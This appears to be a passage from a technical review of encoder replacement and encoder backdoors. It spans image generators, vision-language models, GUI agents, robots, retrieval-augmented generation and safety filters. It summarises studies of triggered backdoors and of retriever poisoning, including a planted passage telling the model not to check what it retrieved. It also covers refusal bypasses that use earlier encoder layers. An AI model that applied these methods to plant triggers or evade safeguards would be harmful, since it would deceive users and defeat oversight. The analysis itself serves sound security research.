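The evidence on artists is less clear. Stability AI also described version 2.1 as much better than 2.0 at various art styles, so the data or the amount of training must have caused some of the loss in the ability to imitate styles. The encoder may well account for the rest, but both announcements describe several changes at once without isolating the encoder's effect.

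A cleaner comparison would be to train the same denoiser on the same pictures with each encoder. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* did this for other encoders, using 46 million image-text pairs and Stable Diffusion's training recipe each time. Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, and testing prompts that name artists, would come much closer to settling Mostaque's claim.

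### Controlling the picture through the encoder alone

Struppek and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone could secretly control Stable Diffusion 1.4 by altering its CLIP text encoder and leaving the denoiser and image decoder unchanged. In their best-known example, replacing one Latin "o" with its Cyrillic lookalike in a prompt for boats on a lake made the system generate an image of the singer Rick Astley.

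When a prompt contained the trigger, the altered encoder was meant to produce the embedding that the original encoder would give for a description chosen by the attacker. For any other prompt, its embedding was meant to stay as close as possible to the original encoder's.

The first aim explains why the attacker needs no access to the denoiser. The triggered embedding closely resembles one that the original encoder would produce for a prompt that actually asked for Rick Astley, and the denoiser already turns such embeddings into good images. The denoiser cannot detect that the embedding doesn't match the user's prompt.

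Struppek and colleagues planted two kinds of target. One replaced the whole prompt, as with Rick Astley, and the other changed a single attribute, for instance by making the picture black-and-white. They also planted as many as 32 triggers in one encoder, and the triggers still worked.

Ordinary prompts produced pictures that differed only slightly from the originals, with no visible loss of quality. The researchers also paired the altered text encoder with CLIP's original image encoder and used the two to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Accuracy fell only slightly from the original 69.8%, even with many triggers planted. These were broad tests, and Chen and Zhu later found damage to ordinary prompts close to a planted style.

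The backdoors did not give full control over the images. Some pictures kept traces of the original subject until Struppek and colleagues inserted more than one trigger character, and attributes sometimes failed to appear on celebrities with a very distinctive look. They also point out that a backdoor fails if its target is something the generator cannot draw, so careful filtering of the denoiser's training data limits what an altered encoder can do. They tested only one generator with one encoder, but expected others to be similarly vulnerable.

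### Three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 seems harder to attack because three encoders process every prompt: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G and T5-XXL. If an attacker alters one, the other two still give the denoiser correct information. To test how much protection this provides, Chen and colleagues altered all seven possible combinations of the encoders, with the same two aims as Struppek and colleagues.

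The targets ranged from a single object to the whole picture. In the object tests, the trigger turned a dog into a cat, a bird, sunglasses, a cup or a banana. The style targets included pencil sketch and pixel art. For actions, the trigger changed a person pointing at an animal into one holding, touching or kissing it. In the last group, the trigger replaced the entire prompt with another, such as "a white teapot".

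| Target | Smallest sufficient set of altered encoders | Attack success rate | Parameters trained with adapters, as a share of all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 0.11% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 0.14% |
| Whole prompt | All three | 98% | 0.2% |

The success rates in the table come from retraining all the weights of the chosen encoders. Low-rank adapters did about as well, with rates of 99% for objects, 100% for styles, 77% for actions and 99% for whole prompts. The largest set of adapters had 11.4 million parameters, compared with 5.58 billion in the three encoders.

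Image quality scores barely changed. Chen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. The unaltered generator scored 24.5, and the versions with adapters scored between 24.3 and 25.0. This score averages over 10,000 general captions, so it could miss damage confined to a few kinds of prompt.

The tests were small, with 50 captions each for styles and whole prompts. Automatic classifiers determined whether each attack had worked, and some of their labels may be wrong. However, the unaltered generator scored 0% on every type of target, so false positives are unlikely to explain the high success rates.

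The object result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on several encoders for safety. Only CLIP-G was altered, and CLIP-L and T5-XXL still gave the denoiser embeddings for a dog, yet it drew the attacker's object every time. The denoiser learned in training how much to rely on each encoder for each aspect of a picture, rather than following the majority, and for these objects it evidently relied on CLIP-G.

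The number of parameters is a poor guide to this influence. T5-XXL contains about 85% of the parameters in the three encoders, but attackers changed objects, styles or actions without modifying it. This may be because CLIP supplies a coarse summary of the prompt and T5-XXL supplies the detail, as the textbook *Generative Models* describes. The object prompts were short, like "a dog on the sofa", so a coarse summary may have been enough. Chen and colleagues did not test long prompts with many objects, which might depend more on T5-XXL.

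Unaltered encoders gave more protection against attacks that replace the whole prompt. Altering both CLIP encoders worked in 70% of cases, which is still a high success rate for an attacker, and altering T5-XXL as well raised this to 98%. Altering T5-XXL and only one CLIP encoder also worked well.

Altering the third encoder left the rate for actions at 76%. All the encoders were altered in that test, so unaltered ones cannot explain the failures. Chen and colleagues suggest that how two figures interact depends partly on what the denoiser has learned about how pictures look.

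Other generators rely on their encoders differently. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in FLUX, which has two text encoders, altering T5-XXL alone could turn a dog into a cat. A developer would have to test each encoder in each generator to learn what it controls.

Using several encoders helps most when an attacker can reach only some of them, for example when the builder downloads each one from a different publisher. But many people download a complete generator as a single package, and whoever altered that package could have altered all three encoders using only small adapters.

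### Refusal training in a model that writes no text

Some text encoders are chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in HiDream-I1. The image generator takes only internal vectors from the chat model, so a user who asks for a violent picture never sees a written refusal from the encoder.

Refusal training could still affect the picture, because it changes the weights that compute the text vectors given to the denoiser. Whether it makes the picture safer depends largely on how the denoiser is trained. For example, refusal training might give descriptions of violence a distinctive component. If the denoiser then trains on violent pictures with their captions, it learns to draw violence from vectors that contain this component, so the component doesn't make the picture safer. Refusal training would help only if it removed details of the request from the vectors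 or led the denoiser towards harmless pictures.

Denoisers respond to deliberate safety-related changes. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) took directions associated with safety from language models such as Llama and Mistral-7B, translated them into a form that suited image generators, and shifted the generators by a chosen amount. With the direction from Llama, the rate of unsafe output from FLUX.1-schnell on a standard set of risky prompts fell from 30.7% to 3.8%. The side effects varied between generators. In Z-Image, strong shifts made pictures match their prompts less well. These results come from an added shift, which may be much larger than any that refusal training produces in normal use.

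In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report the closest controlled measurement of the encoder's own contribution. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter denoiser with different frozen text encoders on about 7.85 million pictures that a safety classifier had labelled safe. They generated 10,000 pictures with each version, using prompts of which nine in ten were meant to elicit unsafe content.

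| Text encoder | Unsafe pictures after training on filtered data | Unsafe pictures after training on unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to suppress unsafe content. Because the two have the same architecture, the drop from 14.7% to 9.6% is good evidence that safety training in an encoder can affect pictures even when the encoder writes no text. The drop was also larger than the effect of removing the unsafe training pictures, which made up 1.2% of the unfiltered data. But SafeCLIP's training targets the embeddings directly, whereas refusal training targets a chat model's replies and may change the embeddings much less.

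Friedrich and colleagues also tried to find where the safety information was. They identified a direction associated with unsafe content in the text vectors and removed it from what the denoiser received. Across 4,000 prompts, the rate of unsafe pictures went from 15.6% to 16.8%. The standard error of each figure is about 0.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They conclude that much of the remaining risk lies in the denoiser, which can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture.

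That result gives some reason to doubt that removing a single refusal direction would change pictures much, but the evidence is indirect. A direction for unsafe content may not be the one that makes a chat model refuse, and the test did not compare a chat model with and without its refusal training. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a new denoiser for each encoder they compared, so their table does not show what happens when someone replaces the encoder in a finished generator.

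People share copies of language models edited to remove refusals, for use as text encoders in image generators. No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how such a copy affects the images. A good experiment would compare the original encoder, the edited copy, and a third version with a random edit of similar size, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Without the third version, any difference might come from giving the denoiser slightly unfamiliar vectors rather than from the loss of refusals.

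A language model's written refusals can affect the image in generators where the model rewrites the prompt first. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) describes a generator whose language model reasons about the user's request, writes a fuller version and passes the embedding of that version to the denoiser. If the model wrote a refusal or a milder description instead, the denoiser would receive the embedding of that text. Replacing the model with an uncensored copy could therefore change both the text and how it is embedded. *Think-Then-Generate* also trains the language model using rewards based on the finished images, so testing the original chat model would not establish how often the trained version refuses.

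## Vision encoders in vision-language models and agents

In a vision-language model, the vision encoder supplies the only description of the image that the language model receives, just as a text encoder supplies an image generator's only description of the prompt. The language model may use the image description to answer a question, choose where to click or move a robot's arm.

### From an image to an answer

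LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, is a simple example. Its CLIP vision encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, called patches. This gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, every vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch of fur can come to reflect the whole dog. A small network called the projection layer then converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, describe a calculation of the form

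answer = LM(P(E(image)), T)

where E is the vision encoder, P the projection layer, T the vectors for the user's text and LM the language model. The language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the image vectors, the text and the tokens already written.

Like a denoiser, the language model cannot check the vectors against the original input. In training, it learns which words go with which image vectors. If an altered encoder gives a photograph of a bus the vectors of a cat, the model was trained to answer "a cat". It can also answer follow-up questions about the cat consistently, because the same vectors remain in its input.

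Safety training may not cover the vectors that a vision encoder produces, because much of it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in written conversations. Bachu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers split a harmful request into harmless text and a malicious image, and obtained harmful answers. When safety training does include images, it normally uses the vectors from one encoder in its default configuration. A builder who changes the encoder or the configuration can't assume that the model will still refuse the same requests.

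### A false scene planted in the encoder

Liu and Zhang consider an attacker who wants the language model to interpret every image carrying a trigger as one chosen picture. In the experiments, the attacker alters the encoder using 5,000 ordinary images and leaves the projection layer and the language model unchanged. The trigger is the same faint noise for every image, and it changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

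Liu and Zhang altered the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 so that the models would describe any image containing a trigger as if it were a chosen picture of a cat lying on a rug. They asked the models to caption 10,000 triggered images from five collections, and counted the attack as successful when the caption contained the main idea of the cat picture. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaVA and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4.

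When Liu and Zhang optimised noise of the same strength against the unaltered encoders, it produced the false scene in only 10% to 53% of LLaVA's captions, depending on the collection, and in at most 3% of MiniGPT-4's. The altered CLIP encoder raised the cosine similarity between the triggered vectors and those of the cat picture from 0.29 to 0.85. For ordinary images, its vectors had a similarity of 0.95 to the original encoder's.

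They also tested both models on eight benchmarks. Three test how well the models caption pictures, two test how well they answer questions about a picture, and three are versions of a test called POPE, which measures whether they can tell if a named object is present. The table gives one benchmark of each kind. The benchmarks use different scales, but a higher score is always better.

| Model | Benchmark | Original encoder | Altered encoder, ordinary images | Altered encoder, triggered images |
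|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Captions (COCO) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Questions (VQAv2) | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Objects (POPE, adversarial) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Captions (COCO) | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Questions (VQAv2) | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Objects (POPE, adversarial) | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |

Liu and Zhang summarise the damage to LLaVA as an average relative error of 77.6% across the eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list imply a figure of about 86%. LLaVA still answered 35% of the questions correctly, though much of that was due to guessing. It was right on 54% of the yes-or-no questions, which made up more than a third of the total, and on about 15% of the open-ended ones.

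The effect on MiniGPT-4's answers was much weaker. Its score had less room to fall, since it had answered only about a quarter of the VQAv2 questions correctly with its original encoder, but the result still suggests that captions alone are not a reliable measure of the damage. A different version of the attack, meant only to make pictures unrecognisable, cut LLaVA's scores on five benchmarks to between 0.3 and 2.4 when the trigger was present and left them about the same when it was not.

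LLaVA-1.5 comes with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, and both versions can use the same encoder. Liu and Zhang transferred the backdoor from the smaller version to the larger one without further training, and it worked on all 2,000 test images. Two earlier attacks that changed the language model had to be repeated for the larger version. The transfer is direct evidence that one altered encoder can compromise several models, although these two are closely related. Unrelated products that load the same encoder would probably also have the backdoor, but Liu and Zhang did not test any.

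Fine-tuning the encoder does not necessarily remove the backdoor. After Liu and Zhang trained the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. A scanner designed to find backdoored encoders also missed it. The trigger is more fragile, because websites often resize or compress pictures, which Liu and Zhang acknowledge can destroy the noise.

### The same weights with a different layer

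In their main experiment, Bachu and colleagues took LLaVA-1.5's image vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder instead of the usual second-to-last layer, without changing any weights. This is possible because every layer produces vectors of the same size. Developers sometimes stop at an earlier layer to save computation, so one could make this change for harmless reasons.

Bachu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision gave more harmful answers when the language model received the output of an earlier layer of the vision encoder instead of the default layer. The tests paired a harmful written request with an unrelated, harmless picture. In one example, a user shows LLaVA-NeXT a photograph of cars and asks for instructions on making a gun. The model refused with the default layer but began to comply with layer 10 or 11. The researchers' explanation is that the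 language model was not trained on vectors from those layers, so its input fell outside the range in which it had learned to refuse.

They then tried to repair LLaVA-1.5 with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better answers. They fed it vectors from a chosen earlier layer and rewarded each answer by

reward = r − η · KL(new model, original model)

where r is a score from a separate model trained on human preferences. KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and η sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The penalty discourages the model from forgetting how to give useful answers. Training changed only a low-rank adapter in the language model, while the vision encoder and projection layer stayed frozen.

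The next table shows the share of harmful answers on a test of ten requests paired with ten pictures. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labeled the answers. Three volunteers also rated a sample of 200 outputs from this and other settings without knowing which setting produced each one.

| Encoder layers used | Llama Guard, before training | Llama Guard, after training | Volunteers, before training | Volunteers, after training |
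|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| 9 to 16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| 17 to 24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 12.7% |

Training helped according to both Llama Guard's labels and the volunteers' ratings, but the two differ on which layers were worst. Answers based on the earliest layers were sometimes incoherent, and Bachu and colleagues note that Llama Guard makes mistakes, such as labelling a single Cyrillic letter unsafe, so the volunteers' ratings are probably the better guide for those layers.

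These averages also don't give the increase over normal use, because the last group includes the default layer. For LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2, the evidence consists of plots and sample answers. In one Llama sample, the model was shown a television and described a photograph of a person holding a crack pipe. This is hard to interpret as a failed refusal, because the model may have misread the picture.

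LLaVA-1.5 answers ordinary picture questions less accurately when it uses earlier encoder layers. Before the safety training, it answered 74.1% correctly with layers 17 to 24, 47.3% with layers 9 to 16 and 24.8% with layers 1 to 8. The training barely changed these figures, so it reduced harmful answers without impairing the model's ability to describe pictures.

The repair works on one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues leave an all-layer version for future work and warn that training on every layer at once might weaken the protection for each one. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem remains. Some newer designs, such as DenseConnector, combine vectors from several layers to improve reasoning, and Bachu and colleagues expect this to widen the range of inputs that safety training has to cover.

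### Computer-use agents

A false description can lead to a harmful action when a vision-language model controls another system, such as a car. To illustrate this, Liu and Zhang asked LLaVA-1.5-13B about a road scene with vehicles stopped at a red light. Given the ordinary picture, the model answered that the driver should slow down. With the trigger added, it described a clear, tree-lined road and answered that the car could keep its speed. This was a single example of written answers with no car involved, and a real driving system might have other sensors or checks that would prevent the mistake.

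*AgentHijack* (2026) lists the steps between a visual error and its consequences for an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The error has to affect the text the model generates, the software has to convert that text into a valid action, and the action has to change something on the computer, such as a configuration file. The study counts an attack as a full success only if that change happens. Its attacker alters part of a web page, not the encoder, but the same standard would suit tests of altered encoders.

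*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on grounding, the step in which an agent's model receives a screenshot and a description such as "the search button" and returns the coordinates to click. The attacker contaminates a small part of the grounding training data so that, when a screenshot contains a particular patch of noise 20 pixels wide, the model returns the patch's position whatever the description. An attacker could hide the patch in an advertisement or a profile picture.

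The researchers trained Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the contaminated data. In separate runs, they altered only the vision part or only the language part and froze the other. They then built agents from the altered models. They fine-tuned some agents on clean examples of phone and web tasks. In the others, GPT-4o planned each step and the altered model, with no further training, only found the place to click.

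The figures below are the share of triggered tests in which the model chose the trigger's position.

| Test | 2B, vision part altered | 2B, language part altered | 7B, vision part altered | 7B, language part altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding screen elements | 93.8% | 77.2% | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuned agent, phone shopping | 74.3% | 16.8% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned agent, web tasks (website set) | 84.2% | 14.3% | 97.2% | 79.1% |
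| GPT-4o planner, web | 85.5% | 37.6% | 83.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o planner, desktop | 38.5% | 20.3% | 39.0% | 24.1% |

On ordinary screens, the backdoored agents worked about as well as agents without a backdoor. With the vision part of the smaller model altered, the phone-shopping agent got 48.9% of steps right, compared with 48.3% without the backdoor. In one triggered case, an agent searching for a MacBook on eBay clicked "Accept All" on a cookie notice that it would otherwise have ignored.

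The tests with GPT-4o are the most relevant to a replaced encoder, because the planner was unmodified and nobody retrained the agent afterwards. Even when GPT-4o specified the right button, the altered model could still return the wrong coordinates. The attack's success rate was much lower on desktop screens. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because desktop screens have a higher resolution, and the model distorts the trigger when it shrinks large screenshots.

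These results measure effects on actions, but only up to the choice of click. The benchmarks use recorded screens, so they don't establish how often a wrong click would lead to a purchase, a data leak or a deleted file. The attack also begins with contaminated training data rather than a replaced encoder.

### Robots

Robot models add one step to the same path. In *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives the image vectors, the written instruction and an extra learned token. A small network then converts the output at that token into movements. For a typical arm, each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

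*BadVLA* (2025) reports a backdoor in OpenVLA, an open robot model. The attacker first trains the vision part to give very different vectors when a trigger is visible, then freezes it and trains the rest of the model on clean data. The trigger could be a block of pixels or an object in the scene, such as a red mug. In simulation, the original model completed 95% to 98% of its tasks. The altered model completed 93% to 100% without a trigger and at most 5% with one. The robot arm typically started normally and then drifted off course. The attacker could make it fail but did not choose what it would do instead.

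The researchers also tested the robot without the second stage, and it failed every task even when no trigger was present. Changing the vision part alone caused a fault that any ordinary test would have found. The attack became hard to notice only after the attacker had adapted the other parts to the new vectors. LLaVA needed no such adaptation in Liu and Zhang's experiments. Robot control may tolerate less drift than captioning, or the *BadVLA* method may disturb ordinary vectors more.

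Harmless replacements also have effects that are hard to predict. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) tested four replacement vision encoders in two finished robot models, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5. They froze the language model and the part that produces movements, and trained only a small new connection. They compared the predicted movements with recorded demonstrations.

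The best replacement encoder had an error 30% to 32% higher than the original encoder's in SmolVLA, but 42% to 43% lower in π0.5. Sending the original encoder's output through the new kind of connection also roughly halved π0.5's error, so the lower error does not prove that the new encoder was better. SigLIP was the best replacement in SmolVLA, but DINOv2 narrowly beat it in π0.5 on tasks that tested spatial reasoning. SigLIP had the lowest ImageNet score of the four, so a developer could not have used that score to choose the best replacement for SmolVLA.

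Zeng and She measured errors in predicted movements rather than task success. Both models had learned to control a different kind of arm from the one in the simulator, so they completed almost no tasks even with their original encoders. *The Imitator Game* (2026) reports success rates for robots that learn a task from a video. Using an encoder called VideoMAE instead of DINOv2 lowered the success rate from 81% to 72% with one method of producing movements, and by 53 percentage points, to 14%, with another method called Diffusion Policy. The effect of changing the encoder therefore depended heavily on the component that used its vectors, as it did for classification and search.

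Researchers disagree about whether robot builders should freeze the encoder. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning it was essential for good control. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) followed their recipe and found that freezing the encoder cut success in simulation by 40%. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), one encoder reached 32.6% success when frozen and 55.6% when fine-tuned, while all the fine-tuned encoders scored between 51.8% and 55.6%. For that robot, fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of encoder. But *MAPS* (2025) found that freezing the vision encoders generally helped, though which parts were best to freeze varied between benchmarks.

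If fine-tuning becomes standard, fewer robots will contain identical copies of a public encoder, but the fine-tuned versions could still inherit its backdoors. Ye and colleagues found that further training on clean data, up to half the amount used in the original training, had little effect on a backdoor in the vision part but considerably weakened one in the language part. *BadVLA* reports that fine-tuning its altered robots on new sets of tasks restored ordinary performance but left the average attack success rate between 91% and 98%.

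## Encoders in retrieval systems and content filters

Search engines and content filters both compare a new embedding with data that a developer prepared earlier using a specific encoder. A search engine compares it with stored document vectors. A filter compares it with a few vectors for forbidden concepts, or checks which side of a learned boundary it falls on. Replacing the encoder changes the new embeddings but not the stored data, so the system then compares one model's output with another's.

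### Indexing, querying and ranking

Dense retrieval searches by comparing embeddings instead of matching words. During indexing, the encoder turns every document into a vector, which the system stores in an index. When a user types a query, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The system ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity or dot product, and returns the top few. Large systems save time with an approximate index, which links neighbouring vectors so that each search examines only a small part of the collection. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from the top documents.

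Documents may be indexed months before a query arrives, but the ranking makes sense only if the same encoder processes both the documents and the query. Suppose a shop's help site has one page about refunds and one about delivery times, and a customer asks how to get their money back. The old encoder gives the query the vector (1, 0), the refund page (0.8, 0.6) and the delivery page (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so cosine similarity equals the dot product. The refund page scores 0.8 and the delivery page scores 0, so the refund page comes first.

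A new encoder produces the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (-y, x). The query is now at (0, 1), the refund page at (-0.6, 0.8) and the delivery page at (-1, 0). The refund page still scores 0.8 and the delivery page still scores 0. But if the developer uses the new encoder for queries and keeps the old document vectors, the delivery page ranks first.

| Encoder for the query | Encoder for the documents | Refund page | Delivery page |
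|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.8 | 0 |
| New | New | 0.8 | 0 |
| New | Old | 0.6 | 1 |

The delivery page is the wrong result but gets a perfect score of 1, so a developer who watched only the top scores might think the search had improved. Re-encoding only the refund page would not fix the ranking, because that page would score 0.8 and the delivery page would still score 1.

Upgrading a commercial encoder can create a mismatch between old and new vectors without an error message. According to Google's developer guide *Embeddings*, vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, and anyone who upgrades must encode all existing data again. Both models produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so checking vector size would not detect a mix of the two.

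Even a single model can produce mismatched vectors. Developers using gemini-embedding-2 put a short task description before each text, and Google tells them to use it consistently. The model also rescales vectors cut to fewer dimensions so that their length is 1, while users of the older model must do this themselves. If they don't, a search that ranks by dot product will favour documents with longer vectors.

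### Re-indexing

The standard way to change the encoder is to build a second index. The old encoder and index keep answering queries while the new encoder encodes the documents. The developers then test the new index, switch users to it and delete the old one. Every query goes to an index built with the same encoder, so the results stay sound. But *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the process doubles storage while it lasts and takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents.

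Encoding a whole collection again is expensive, so some organisations do it gradually in the background. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) points out that this can leave old and new vectors in one index. A document with an old vector may then be almost impossible to find, although it is still in the collection.

Vejendla's alternative is an adapter, a small function that converts each query vector from the new encoder into the old encoder's form so that the old index still works. He fitted adapters on 20,000 documents encoded by both models and tested them on collections of a million items. The simplest adapter was a rotation, and the best was a small neural network. The adapters recovered 94% to 99% of the results that the new encoder found with a full new index, compared with 59% to 72% without an adapter.

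The figures without an adapter are surprisingly high, since Maystre and colleagues found that mixing encoders made retrieval fail almost completely. They are also hard to interpret, because one text encoder produces vectors of 384 numbers and the other 768, and a system cannot compare these vectors until their sizes match.

Zhao and colleagues object to the baseline because a developer considering an adapter needs to know whether it beats the old encoder, which already works with the old index. In one of their upgrades, from the encoder MiniLM to bge-base, the share of relevant documents in the top ten rises from 83.4% to 88.1%. An adapter in this case therefore has to keep at least 94.7% of the new encoder's performance to be worth installing. The rotation kept 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter kept 64%.

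Adapters beat the old model in only one upgrade, between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and the improvement was too small to matter. The two studies' results may differ partly because Vejendla used documents as queries and counted agreement with the new encoder as success. Zhao and colleagues used search queries and relevance judgments, which are closer to what users need.

They also tested a method that lets the old index nominate candidates. The new encoder then encodes those candidates, unless it has already done so, and ranks them. If there are N documents and each query brings up K candidates, the expected share of the collection encoded after m queries is at most

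1 - (1 - K/N)^m

For a million passages and 50 candidates per query, this limit came to 29% by the end of the test. The measured share was lower, at 25% to 27%, because popular documents appear among the candidates for many queries. In the MiniLM upgrade, the method came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's performance after encoding 26% of the collection. But operators cannot retire the old index until the new encoder has processed every document, so the method only postpones the work.

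### Backward-compatible embeddings

A developer can instead train the new encoder so that its vectors work with the old ones. Shen, Xiong and colleagues introduced this approach for face search in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020). They call a new encoder compatible if queries encoded with it get better results from the old index than queries encoded with the old encoder.

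Their method reuses the old encoder's classifier, the layer that learned to name the person in each training photograph. The new encoder trains with two penalties:

loss = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ · L(old classifier, new encoder)

L is the usual penalty for naming the wrong person, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The old classifier stays fixed, so the new encoder can reduce the second term only by mapping each person's photographs to the region that the old classifier assigns to that person. It can still rearrange the vectors within each region.

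Shen and colleagues trained the old encoder on photographs of half the celebrities in a collection of 59,000, and the new encoders on photographs of all of them. They then tested how often a search found the right person when the system was set to return a false match for 1% of people not in the index.

| Encoder for queries | Encoder for the index | Right person found |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
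| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from the old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, trained for compatibility | Old | 67.2% to 70.7% |
| New, trained for compatibility | The same new encoder | 73.6% to 74.4% |
| New, trained independently | The same new encoder | 76.9% |

The best compatible encoder delivered about 65% of the possible improvement without re-encoding any stored photographs. However, even with a completely new index, the compatible encoders did worse than the independent one. *BT^2* (2022) argues that a single representation may be unable to offer both full compatibility and the best performance, and adds extra dimensions to accommodate both.

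Compatibility can extend over several versions. Shen and colleagues trained a third encoder to match the second, and it also worked with the first encoder's index. However, when they made a small design change, adding a layer that removes negative numbers from the new vectors, the share of people found in the old index fell below 18%.

Many organisations also use the same vectors for purposes the encoder's developers did not plan for. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) considers keeping every old encoder running for these users, but each new version then adds another set of embeddings to compute and store. The linear map in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* avoids this extra computation and storage, and its developers report no loss of performance in live tests.

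Compatible training also has to happen while the developer trains the encoder, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished encoder. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) addresses this with an adapter trained on embeddings the models have already produced.

### Altered retrievers

Shen and colleagues test compatibility by average search accuracy, which an attacker can preserve while changing the results for a few chosen queries.

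Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, tested maliciously altered search encoders in programming assistants that search a collection of code before writing their own. They assume that a developer downloads the encoder from a public site such as Hugging Face without knowing that an attacker has altered it. They also assume that the attacker cannot change the language model but can get a few pieces of insecure code into the collection, which is plausible when developers gather code from public websites.

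The researchers added ten insecure snippets to a collection of about 22,000. They targeted queries containing one common word, such as "file", and separately tested three such words, each of which appeared in 6% to 8% of queries. At least one insecure snippet reached the top five results for 37% to 50% of targeted queries when the attacker knew the collection's contents, and for 39% to 51% when the attacker did not. The paper's summary reports 51%, the highest of the six results, which average 43%.

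The assistants then wrote insecure code more often. GPT-4o did so for 29% to 41% of targeted queries, up from 18% without an attack, and DeepSeek-R1 for 24% to 42%, up from 8%. A language model judged whether the code was insecure, so these rates are less certain than the search results.

Li and colleagues measured ordinary search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the right snippet comes first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The altered encoders scored between 0.657 and 0.669, and the clean one scored 0.614. A developer choosing by this score would have preferred an altered encoder. The researchers suggest that the attack training happened to sharpen some distinctions, but they did not test this.

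The scores for the altered encoders also leave out the targeted queries, though including them might not have changed the scores much. If 8% of queries were targeted and their average score fell from 0.66 to 0.33, the overall score would fall by only 0.026, less than the unexplained rise.

In *DisarmRAG* (2026; first version 2025), Dai, Ji and colleagues studied question answering. They too assume an altered encoder from a public site and a few planted documents. One planted passage contains an instruction to the language model not to check what it has retrieved, and others support a false answer.

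For two versions of the Contriever encoder, the chosen passage appeared in the top five results for 96% to 100% of targeted questions. GPT-4o mini gave the false answer, without also giving the right one, to 94% of the targeted questions from one dataset, compared with 48% under the best attack that only planted documents.

When the attack targeted one question per encoder, standard retrieval scores on three datasets fell by at most 1.13 percentage points. With 25 targets, the largest drop was about 5 points. Another encoder, GTE, lost up to 3.5 points, so the attack can noticeably lower ordinary retrieval scores.

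Dai and colleagues had a higher success rate partly because their goal was narrower. In their main test, they altered the encoder separately for each of 100 questions per dataset, while Li and colleagues targeted every query containing a common word. When Dai and colleagues altered one encoder to target 25 questions, the chosen passage still reached the top five at least 95% of the time, but the rate of false answers fell to between 78% and 83%.

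Both attacks need planted documents as well as an altered encoder, so an organisation that searches only its own carefully controlled files is less exposed than one that collects text from the web. An altered encoder could still hide a genuine document by ranking it low, without any planted text, but neither study measured this.

### Filters with stored concepts

A content filter can use the same kind of comparison to find unsafe images. The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is the best-known example. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) describes how it works. After the generator finishes a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector v. The filter compares v with 17 fixed vectors c₁ to c₁₇, which CLIP's text encoder produced from descriptions of sensitive concepts. It rejects the picture if

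cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ

for any concept i, where tᵢ is that concept's threshold. A further set of "special care" concepts makes the filter stricter. If the picture is close to one of these, the filter lowers the other thresholds. The user receives a black image in place of a rejected one.

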